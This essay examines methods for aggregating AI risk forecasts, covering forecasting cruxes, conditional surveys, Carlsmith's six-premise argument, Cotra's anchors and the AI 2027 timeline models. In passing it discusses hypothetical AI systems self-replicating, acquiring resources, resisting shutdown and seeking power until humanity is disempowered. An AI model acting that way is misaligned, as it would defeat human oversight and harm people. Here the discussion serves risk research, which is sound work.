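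### Why the cruxes closed so little of the gap

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. They turned the best 33 into short forecasting questions and studied a few in more depth. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event it described was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how much the answer should change each person's view and narrow the gap between their views.

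One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This figure averages over both possible answers, so a surprising result could matter more.

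Part of the explanation is that a person's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. Some event might change the sceptics' minds dramatically, but they must think such an event unlikely.

The two groups also wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. The report gives two examples of what a fairly informative question would look like:

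- A concerned participant at 25% gives some event a 20% chance. Their risk estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't.
- A sceptic at 1% also gives some event a 20% chance. Their estimate would rise to 3.37% if it happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't.

The first participant is waiting for unlikely good news and the second for unlikely bad news. By the entropy measure described earlier, learning the answer would remove only about 5% of the first participant's uncertainty and 9% of the second's.

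People can also interpret the same question differently. If it asks about an AI system resisting shutdown, someone who already fears AI may picture the system defying governments, while a sceptic may picture a case that only technically fits the wording.

These results limit what model expansion can achieve with near-term cruxes. A modeller could add METR's finding as a variable and specify how each side would respond to it, but about 95% of the expected disagreement would remain elsewhere in the model. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about combinations of cruxes, so several surprises together might reduce the disagreement more. They may also have missed better questions, or events before 2030 may be weak evidence about the 70 years that follow.

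### Two starting points

Both groups strongly expected powerful AI this century, as the bottom row of the table shows. But they disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people in every relevant area, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The two groups disagreed because they made different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that humans, a more intelligent species, drove large mammals to extinction on most continents after arriving there. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real examples.

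Sceptics argued that extinction requires a long series of failures, each of which might not happen. At least one concerned participant made the same kind of argument about survival, saying that it requires a long series of successes. Both sides can multiply probabilities correctly and still reach very different answers, because they disagree about what happens by default.

The median sceptic said AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future by 2450, while the median concerned participant said 2045. A government that planned for the midpoint, around 2248, would be about two centuries too late if the concerned group is right and two centuries too early if the sceptics are.

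Part of the gap in the catastrophe forecasts therefore concerns timing. The groups gave similar probabilities, 30% and 40%, to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. The longer period and the broader definition may both have brought the forecasts closer together, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

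### Risk under slow and rapid progress

If people disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, a survey can ask them for a forecast under each possibility. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, did this in its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results.

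In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The panel defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities that AI would cause one:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
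| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These conditional forecasts show how the risk depends on the pace of AI progress, which a single average would hide, so readers can apply their own view of that pace. Leaving aside the moderate scenario, someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance would combine the figures for 2100 into a risk of 2.8%, and someone who gives it a 90% chance would get 9.2%. If both reported only those totals, nobody could tell that they agreed about the risk in each scenario.

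Disagreement about pace could therefore change the median expert's estimate by at most a factor of five, but the medians in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of about 170. Although the comparison is rough because the questions and participants were different, it suggests that most of that gap comes from disagreement about what advanced AI will do.

Each conditional forecast still combines several scenarios. Progress might be slow because the technology is difficult, or because a moratorium stops the leading companies. In Model B, technical difficulty could give everyone time to prepare, whereas a moratorium would put less careful developers in the lead. A forecaster asked only about "slow progress" has to weight these scenarios by how likely each seems.

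The 8-point difference between the scenarios is between two observed futures, so it isn't an estimate of what a government would gain by slowing AI down. Some of the difference is probably causal, because both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. To isolate the causal part, a survey would have to specify who slowed AI and how.

Forecasters also disagreed within each scenario. Some thought smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protective rules before 10% of the population died, while others were less confident. A median of 10% could come from experts clustered around that figure or from two groups far apart. The median of the 22 participants, for example, fell between the two camps.

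The experts also differed over what counts as an AI catastrophe. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow scenario. Those who gave AI a high share thought it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. Others treated risks such as pandemics and wars as largely separate from AI.

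Experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Since the superforecasters' figure was higher, general optimism about AI can't fully explain their low estimates of existential risk.

### Pace or consequences

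*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether people disagree mainly about the pace of AI. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that forecasters who expected very different economic effects were disagreeing "about the AI, not about the economics". The study reached the opposite conclusion.

They surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with several other groups. Each economist gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and forecast US economic growth in each case. The economists also gave a low and a high estimate of growth, both overall and for the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues fitted a distribution to each economist's answers, worked out what those answers implied for the slow and moderate scenarios combined, and pooled everything into one mixture. Then they used the law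 of total variance to divide the uncertainty about growth in 2030 into four parts:

| Source of variation | Share of total variance |
| --- | --- |
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Differences between scenarios in each economist's own forecasts | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists that comes from the scenarios | 0.3% |

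The first and third rows show how unsure individual economists are, while the second and fourth show how much they disagree with each other. The second row accounts for 98% of that disagreement, which is strong evidence that economists' disagreement about growth is not mainly about the pace of AI. They disagreed about pace too, with the middle half putting the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%, but that made little difference to their growth forecasts.

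Disagreement about the pace of AI progress made little difference partly because these economists expected AI to have a modest effect on growth. Their median forecasts for annual growth were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. On those figures, raising the chance of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20% adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to expected growth. If they had expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, as some writers have suggested, the disagreement would have mattered far more.

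The method may also count some disagreement about pace as disagreement about consequences. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two economists can read the same scenario and imagine different things, but they think the written explanations make this a minor problem. Combining the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar effect, because disagreement about which of the two is more likely is counted in the second row. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests this accounts for about 2 of the 16.1 percentage points, too little to change the conclusion.

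Disagreement about consequences matters more for some longer-term outcomes. It accounts for 39.7% of the variance in forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, while disagreement that comes from the scenarios accounts for 0.2%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a paper on the panel's early surveys by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), reports that experts' individual uncertainty and the disagreement between them each made up about half the variation across all its questions. The economists' growth forecasts are therefore unusually easy to pool, because a typical economist's own range already covers much of what the others believe.

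None of these figures measures disagreement about catastrophe, and applying the percentages to it would be misleading. Suppose we apply the same law to the medians from the adversarial collaboration, counting a catastrophe as 1 and no catastrophe as 0. Disagreement between the groups makes up only about 11% of the variance, even though one group's estimate is some 170 times the other's. Most of the variance comes from the concerned group's estimate of 20%, which leaves the outcome very uncertain even if it is exactly right. A disagreement that matters a great deal for policy can therefore account for only a small share of the variance.

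### Causal claims in podcast interviews

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many AI researchers and executives have appeared, to find out which steps in an argument people reject. The study first appeared in December 2025, and its September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes.

They used language models to break each guest's argument into five types of premises: facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and value judgements. The models then compared optimists with pessimists, including people who had never spoken to each other, and identified pairs of claims that couldn't both be true. A "root" disagreement was one that didn't depend on any of the others.

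On existential risk, 40.1% of the guests' root disagreements were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts and only 11.1% about values. Factual premises made up 38.6% of all the premises in these arguments, about twice their share of the disagreements. Causal premises made up only 28.6%, so they were a disproportionate source of conflict.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun expected AI to improve gradually and thought good AI systems would protect people from harmful ones, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thought permanent control would require enormously complex software to run without a bug for a century or more, and that people would get no second chance after an existential failure. Both considered extinction unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether safety measures could keep pace with AI and whether society could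 recover from a failure.

LeCun's and Yampolskiy's causal models differ in structure, since only LeCun's includes a path from a dangerous failure back to safety. Researchers could build an extended model that includes that path as a variable, then ask which failures people could recover from and how quickly defences would have to work.

The two sides weren't uniform either. Koçak and colleagues catalogued more than 30 causal mechanisms on each side of the existential risk debate. Twelve pessimistic speakers described a superintelligence pursuing goals that left no place for humans, while others worried that technology would outpace human oversight. Ten optimists saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and others argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it. Averaging only the pessimists' views, or only the optimists', could still combine incompatible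 models.

The study counts conflicting premises, so it is less informative about how much each disagreement matters. Abandoning one premise might change a guest's risk estimate much more than abandoning another. Causal claims and forecasts can also be hard to tell apart. In the debate about jobs, forecasts were the largest category, at 47.8% of root disagreements, but a forecast that new jobs will replace old ones depends on a view of what creates jobs.

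Language models also had to infer unstated premises in 76% of the arguments. Two human reviewers checked 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196. This supports the extraction of premises, but not necessarily the later comparisons between speakers. Koçak and colleagues take some reassurance from the adversarial collaboration, which used a completely different method and also pointed more to causal models and forecasts than to values.

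### Selected samples and sensitive questions

The results of all these projects depend on who agreed to take part. The adversarial collaboration had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 completed the survey and 121 remained after screening. The economists who replied were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. The researchers reweighted the results by experience and region, but that can't correct for differences in views that neither captures. They acknowledge that people who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years may also be missing.

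A survey's invitation list can exclude a whole way of thinking about AI risk. In a discussion of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a commenter pointed out that AI ethicists are unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security". The same discussion cites extinction forecasts from the 2022 tournament that ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. When forecasts differ this much, inviting a slightly different group could change the average substantially.

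The format of a question can matter even more. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute reported an experiment in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median answer of 5%. When asked for a "one in X" chance and shown examples of other unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, they gave a median of one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The second version both changed the scale and added examples, so this comparison alone doesn't show which mattered more.

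Answers to scenario questions can be mistaken for probabilities. An early survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked experts to predict what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute first presented this as a 23% probability, then corrected it after critics objected. Someone who is certain that 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario gives it no chance of being the majority's choice, yet their answer looks the same as a 23% probability. Combining the panel's conditional forecasts into an overall risk requires probabilities for the scenarios, which predicted vote shares don't provide.

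Errors in very small probabilities matter most for the geometric mean of odds because it is so sensitive to extreme forecasts. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' lowest forecast rose from one in a billion to one in a million, and one sceptic's forecast rose only because the first entry contained a typo. Raising one forecast that much barely changes the sceptics' arithmetic mean, but it increases the geometric mean of their odds by 87%. Few people can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk by introspection, so anyone using the geometric mean should check the smallest forecasts with the people who gave them.

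## AI risk estimates that blend different arguments

One person's risk estimate can blend different arguments, just as a survey average blends different people's views. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% may have multiplied the probabilities of several steps, averaged rival theories about when powerful AI will arrive, and then lowered the result because sensible people disagree. Several well-known estimates include the reasoning behind them, so we can see where they combine rival theories.

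### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They would also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises, and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

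| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
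| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives only the new overall probability, so readers can't tell which premises' probabilities he changed.

The six original numbers are more useful than their product. Someone who now regards the first premise as certain can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the total from 5.1% to 7.9%. But the other probabilities may need to change too. Carlsmith remarked that 50 years is a long time to make progress on building safe systems, the difficulty of which is the third premise. If the systems arrive in 2028, researchers will have had seven years. The 40% for that premise is therefore an average over early and late arrival, and anyone who expects early arrival should probably use a higher figure.

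The 65% estimate for the fourth premise blends two causal stories. Carlsmith expected early accidents to serve as warnings, and companies to have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. Carlsmith also expected less responsible developers to take the risk anyway and put pressure on everyone else. This second story is close to Model B, in which a moratorium helps the wrong people. The estimate doesn't separate out the danger from careless developers, so we can't use it to predict what a moratorium would do. Carlsmith deliberately did not address which interventions would help.

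Two people can also reach the same total for different reasons. Someone who swapped the figures for the third and fourth premises would still get 5%, but would worry more about whether anyone can build safe systems and less about whether people would deploy unsafe ones.

Carlsmith warns against relying heavily on the overall estimate. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with Carlsmith's mood. People may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises can lower the result. To check for this, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. But Carlsmith already had the first answer in mind, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference.

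### Averaging the premises across people

Carlsmith also warns that people struggle to imagine the earlier premises having come true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) find in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependence. They recommend basing estimates on causal scenarios that show how the steps are linked.

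Averaging across people can create this error even if each person avoids it. Suppose half of a group gives all six premises a probability of 0.9, and the other half gives them all 0.1. The first half's product is 0.9⁶, or 53%, and the second half's is one in a million, so the two products average about 27%. Averaging each premise first gives 0.5 for every premise and a product of 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. This mistake is much less serious with two premises.

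The averages have to be conditional, as Carlsmith's probabilities are. As in the two-step case, each premise that comes true shifts weight towards the people who expected it. The group's probabilities for the six premises, in order, should therefore be 50%, 82%, 89% and then about 90% for each of the last three, which multiply to 27%. Calculating them requires each person's full set of answers, not just the average answer for each premise.

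The error is smaller when people disagree less. If one half gives every premise a probability of 0.6 and the other half gives 0.4, the average of the products is 2.5% and the product of the averages is still 1.6%.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

The 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk*, published under the name Froolow, simulated many possible worlds instead of averaging the estimates for each premise. It surveyed people about a similar chain of steps and used their answers to generate "synthetic forecasts", each with its own risk of catastrophe. The risk was below 1% in about a third of these simulated worlds and above 35% in about 8%. The essay's headline figure was a risk of 1.6%, based on the geometric mean of the odds. (The match with the 1.6% above is a coincidence.) The arithmetic mean was 9.65%.

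Readers objected that the probability of an event across possible worlds is the arithmetic mean of its probabilities in those worlds. In one of their examples, a player wins if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the player considers these equally likely. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so the player should use the arithmetic mean, 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. At 25%, a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is worth $5 on average. A player who used 9% would expect to lose $11 and turn it down.

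The essay's defenders replied that its data were people's opinions, and that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for pooling the opinions of equally informed people. That could justify pooling the answers about each step this way, but not averaging over worlds we might be living in.

Even the arithmetic mean depends on how the worlds were simulated. If a simulation draws the answer to each step from a different respondent, it loses the correlation between each person's answers. In the divided group above, most simulated worlds would mix 0.9s and 0.1s, although nobody holds such a view, and the average risk would be 1.6% instead of 27%.

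Froolow thought the choice of mean mattered less than the full distribution, and compared acting on an average with buying trousers with 1.97 legs. But a distribution of risks has its own ambiguity. A commenter described the same 10% risk in three ways:

- an even chance that the risk is 9.9% or 10.1%
- an even chance that it is 19% or 1%
- a 10% chance that it is 99.1%, and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%

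All three can describe the same draw from a set of urns, but they divide it into stages differently. Safety work looks least useful in the third because the outcome seems almost settled, but that conclusion holds only if nobody can influence which kind of world we are in.

Suppose a quarter of experts consider safe AI easy to build and three quarters consider it hopeless. If the difficulty is a fact of nature, research may achieve little. But the experts might instead expect a three-quarters chance that anyone can build advanced AI, including groups with no safety team. Then a policy that restricts who can build it could greatly reduce the risk. The survey answers are the same under both interpretations, so a funder can't tell from them which one is right.

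### Cotra's anchors

For the first premise, Carlsmith relied partly on research at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where both Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra worked. In a 2020 draft report, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system with effects as large as those of the industrial revolution. Nobody knew the answer, so Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors, and weighted them:

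| Anchor | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Training a brain-sized neural network on short tasks | 20% |
| The same, on tasks of medium length | 30% |
| The same, on long tasks | 15% |
| A network with about as much information as the human genome | 10% |
| Computation performed over the whole of evolution | 10% |
| More than any of these | 10% |

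The first and sixth anchors differ by a factor of about 10¹⁷ because they are different theories of why producing intelligence takes so much computation. Cotra combined the weighted distribution with forecasts of computing costs and spending to get a median date of around 2050. In 2022, Cotra moved the date to around 2040, but both dates now look late.

Averaging is easier to defend here than in the moratorium example. The anchors are all estimates of the same quantity, and Cotra listed each one with its weight, so a reader who thought the comparison with evolution was irrelevant could remove it and recalculate. The last row also allows for every anchor being too low. But all the anchors assume that computation is what limits progress, so changing the weights can't test that assumption.

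### A curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group published it with a model of when AI could replace the best programmers at AI companies. One version of the model used AI's "time horizon", the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a person. The forecasters put about 40% of the weight on exponential growth, in which each doubling takes the same amount of time, and about 40% on a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

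The pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what the second curve implies. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the total time for all future doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, whatever the starting point. It would do so on the same date even if AI could initially manage only tasks lasting a nanosecond.

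The choice of curve matters more than some of the disagreements between the forecasters. Lifland thought AI would need a time horizon of 10 years to replace the programmers, and Nikola Jurkovic, another forecaster on the project, thought 1.5 months would be enough. We can calculate how long each would take from a starting horizon of 15 minutes, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year and leaving out the model's allowance for AI speeding up its own development:

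| | To reach 1.5 months | To reach 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling takes equally long | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months |

The forecasters' disagreement about the threshold shifts the predicted date by more than two years under exponential growth and by eight months under the other curve. A mixture of the two gives a range of dates, but its median does not show how much the answer depends on the choice of curve. The data could not settle that choice. There were only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two different superexponential curves to them almost equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

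The model also assumed under every curve that AI would speed up AI research, so even the "exponential" curve grew faster than exponentially. Projected backwards, this assumption implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress on algorithms by 3% to 30%. The write-up of the forecasters' preferred version of the model included a curve fitted to benchmark scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed those choices.

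Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. *AI 2027* had published the code, so critics could change the weights themselves. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that praises titotal's critique, the writer recalls running the simulation with the probability of superexponential growth set to roughly zero.

The project's next model had 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's alternative. One parameter in the project's model measured how quickly successive doublings become easier. It replaced the choice between two curves with a continuous quantity, as advocates of model expansion recommend. This made the disagreement explicit but did not resolve it. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that parameter could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

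### Three anchors in August, a surprise in November

By August 2026, the project no longer relied on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated the date of an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. They used three methods, based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Each forecaster weighted the three methods, and the model combined the results into a mixture.

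For the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, an uplift of 2, and that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months. He estimated that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident after finding that all three methods gave nearly the same date. But Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. The methods also feed into the same larger model. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

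The August forecast also stopped blending answers to two different questions. Until then, some of the forecasters had predicted when each milestone would happen, including any delay caused by governments, while others had assumed that nothing would slow development down. From August, they all forecast when each milestone would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated a speed-up from AI of 1.7 times in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's entire human research staff, to arrive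 in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

They reported the methods behind this forecast side by side. Extending the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which experiments to run gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Other simple projections gave dates from mid-2027 to the end of that year. Keeping only the existing model's simulated futures that matched the observed speed-up gave a median of February 2027.

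The forecasters could do that last step, a Bayesian update, only because they could still generate the individual futures. The result still warrants caution because it relies on a small and unusual set of simulations from a model that had given the evidence a low probability. Requiring the simulations to also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026 gave a later date. Lifland and colleagues are trying to work out where the model went wrong but have no firm conclusions yet.

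Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later, then earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows his median date for human-level AI moving from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, and to the end of 2029 that August. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought his date for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure they later revised to 75%. By November, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

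In 2025, titotal was at first content to wait for *AI 2027*'s predictions to fail. Its dates now look much better than titotal expected. But that doesn't justify the original curve, which would have given nearly the same date whatever AI could do in 2025. A forecast can be close to right even when the structure behind it is wrong, and that structure would still have misled anyone who used it to predict the effect of a moratorium.

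### Whole accounts of AI's future

*AI 2027* is a complete causal account of a possible future, from the first automated programmers to two alternative endings. Its writers never presented it as their average expectation. Scott Alexander, one of them, described it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile case for fast progress. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that 2027 was close to the single most likely year, and that a detailed scenario is useful even if unlikely to come true. A year can be the most likely one and still fall well before the median if the later possibilities are spread over decades.

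Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a rival account the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean something like electricity or the internet, which transformed society, but slowly, as people and organisations learned to use them. They reject the view of AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own.

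The two groups later published a joint statement. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until strong artificial general intelligence is built, and that strong AGI will not be a normal technology if it is built and deployed in the near future. Much of their apparent clash of worldviews therefore depends on whether strong AGI arrives soon, which a larger model could include as a variable.

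On 10 November 2026, the same day Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan updated their opposing view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They chart views of AI on two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. They place themselves high on both. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects.

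The bottlenecks could also become a variable. Let d be the number of years society needs to absorb a new ability, and c the level of AI capability relative to today's. A deliberately simple equation is

d = d₀ / c^k

where d₀ is the delay today and k determines how far more capable AI shortens it. If k is 0, a 20-year delay remains 20 years however capable AI becomes. If k is 1, a tenfold increase in capability cuts it to two years. *AI 2027* requires a high value of k, because AI automates the whole economy within a year or two of becoming superintelligent. Kapoor and colleagues expect a low one. Researchers could estimate k by watching whether hospitals or courts adopt new systems faster as the systems improve.

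The larger model would also help people find possible actions. People who expect superintelligence to cure most diseases quickly are often told that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept this but ask whether drug testing can be made faster, which would reduce d₀. Neither a forecast of rapid cures nor one of long delays includes that option.

Capability is harder to share across world models. The AI Futures Project's model puts it on a single scale, although its forecasters say that treating training computation as the one number behind it seems "increasingly fraught". Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap in capability between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead cite early results in which an AI model matched human experts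 at choosing experiments on tasks with checkable answers. These findings seem to conflict on a single scale, but a model with a separate scale for each kind of task could accommodate both. The dispute would then be about how quickly progress on one kind of task carries over to the other.

Some differences between AI risk arguments would not fit into any single causal model. *AI 2027* builds a detailed scenario from recent trends, while Narayanan and Kapoor start from how earlier technologies spread. Nothing in either account determines which method deserves more trust, so a forecaster can only weight the two methods and has to choose the weights on other grounds.

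A shared forecast also wouldn't settle what to aim for. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself and want society to become more resilient. The two groups could agree on every probability and still differ in their values, because they could disagree about how much benefit from AI is worth giving up for a given reduction in risk. Averaging that disagreement into a risk estimate would make it harder to find.

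### The case for blending weak models

Nobody can build a reliable model of everything that matters, so there is a serious case for combining several poor ones. *Model combination and adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) distinguishes two ways of forecasting. To predict how long a project will take, someone using an inside view works through the details and adds up the time for each step. Someone using an outside view ignores the details and looks at how long similar projects took. Muehlhauser thinks inside views work best when people understand the causes well and few similar cases exist, and outside views work best when the similar cases have similar causes.

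AI risk meets neither condition well. For such cases, Muehlhauser recommends combining several outside views into a preliminary forecast, then adjusting it with whatever the inside view adds. Someone estimating the effects of advanced AI might consider earlier technologies, the arrival of more capable species and how past predictions of doom turned out, since no single comparison is clearly right.

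*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, Holden Karnofsky's 2014 essay for the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a broader case for using cluster thinking to make decisions. Cluster thinking looks at a decision from several perspectives and weighs what each one recommends, without letting a very uncertain perspective dominate. Sequence thinking builds one chain of reasoning, makes a best guess at each step and accepts the conclusion. Karnofsky thought that the world probably has a greater shortage of sequence thinking, however, and tried to combine the two.

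Unlike an ordinary average of probabilities, cluster thinking limits the influence of uncertain perspectives. If one of ten equally weighted models puts the risk at 90%, the average is at least 9%, however speculative that model is. Cluster thinking also combines recommendations rather than risks. For the moratorium, it would show one perspective in favour and one against, whereas averaging gives a 16% risk either way, which suggests that the choice doesn't matter.

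The correction by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg described earlier, which allows for the chance that an argument is flawed, is the most precise outside correction. Their example uses a risk of one in a billion. AI sceptics' estimates are much larger, but the possibility of a flaw can still account for most of the overall risk. Suppose a sceptic's argument implies a risk of 0.1%, but the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 5%. The overall risk is then 0.59%, almost six times the original figure.

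For Carlsmith's estimate, the same correction is smaller and could raise or lower the total. Assuming a 20% chance that the six-premise argument is flawed, the total falls from 5.1% to 4.3% if the risk in that case is 1%, and rises to 8.1% if the risk is 20%. Doubt about an argument is therefore a reason to lower its estimate only if the risk would be below that estimate were the argument flawed.

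### Keeping the correction visible

None of these arguments requires a forecaster to hide the components of a blended estimate. Carlsmith had two doubts that came from outside the six-premise argument: such specific visions of the future are usually wrong, and most of the people Carlsmith discussed AI risk with were already worried about it. Carlsmith tried to "hazily incorporate" both doubts into the premise probabilities. This is honest, but readers who share the doubts can't tell how much Carlsmith has already deducted, so they might count the same doubts twice if they lower the 5% estimate further.

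In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters reported their corrections separately from their models' results. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Halstead thought this was overconfident, partly because of unknown problems with the model, and lowered it to 60%. Reporting both numbers lets readers judge the model and the correction separately.

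Readers can also check a correction if it is published separately from the model's forecast. In 2025, Lifland's model predicted that superhuman programmers would arrive in December 2028, and Lifland moved the median to 2030 to allow for unknown errors. In August 2026, Lifland still thought 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues were predicting fully automated research in 2027, so the correction appears to have moved the forecast in the wrong direction. If Lifland had published only the 2030 date, readers could not have distinguished the model's error from the correction's.

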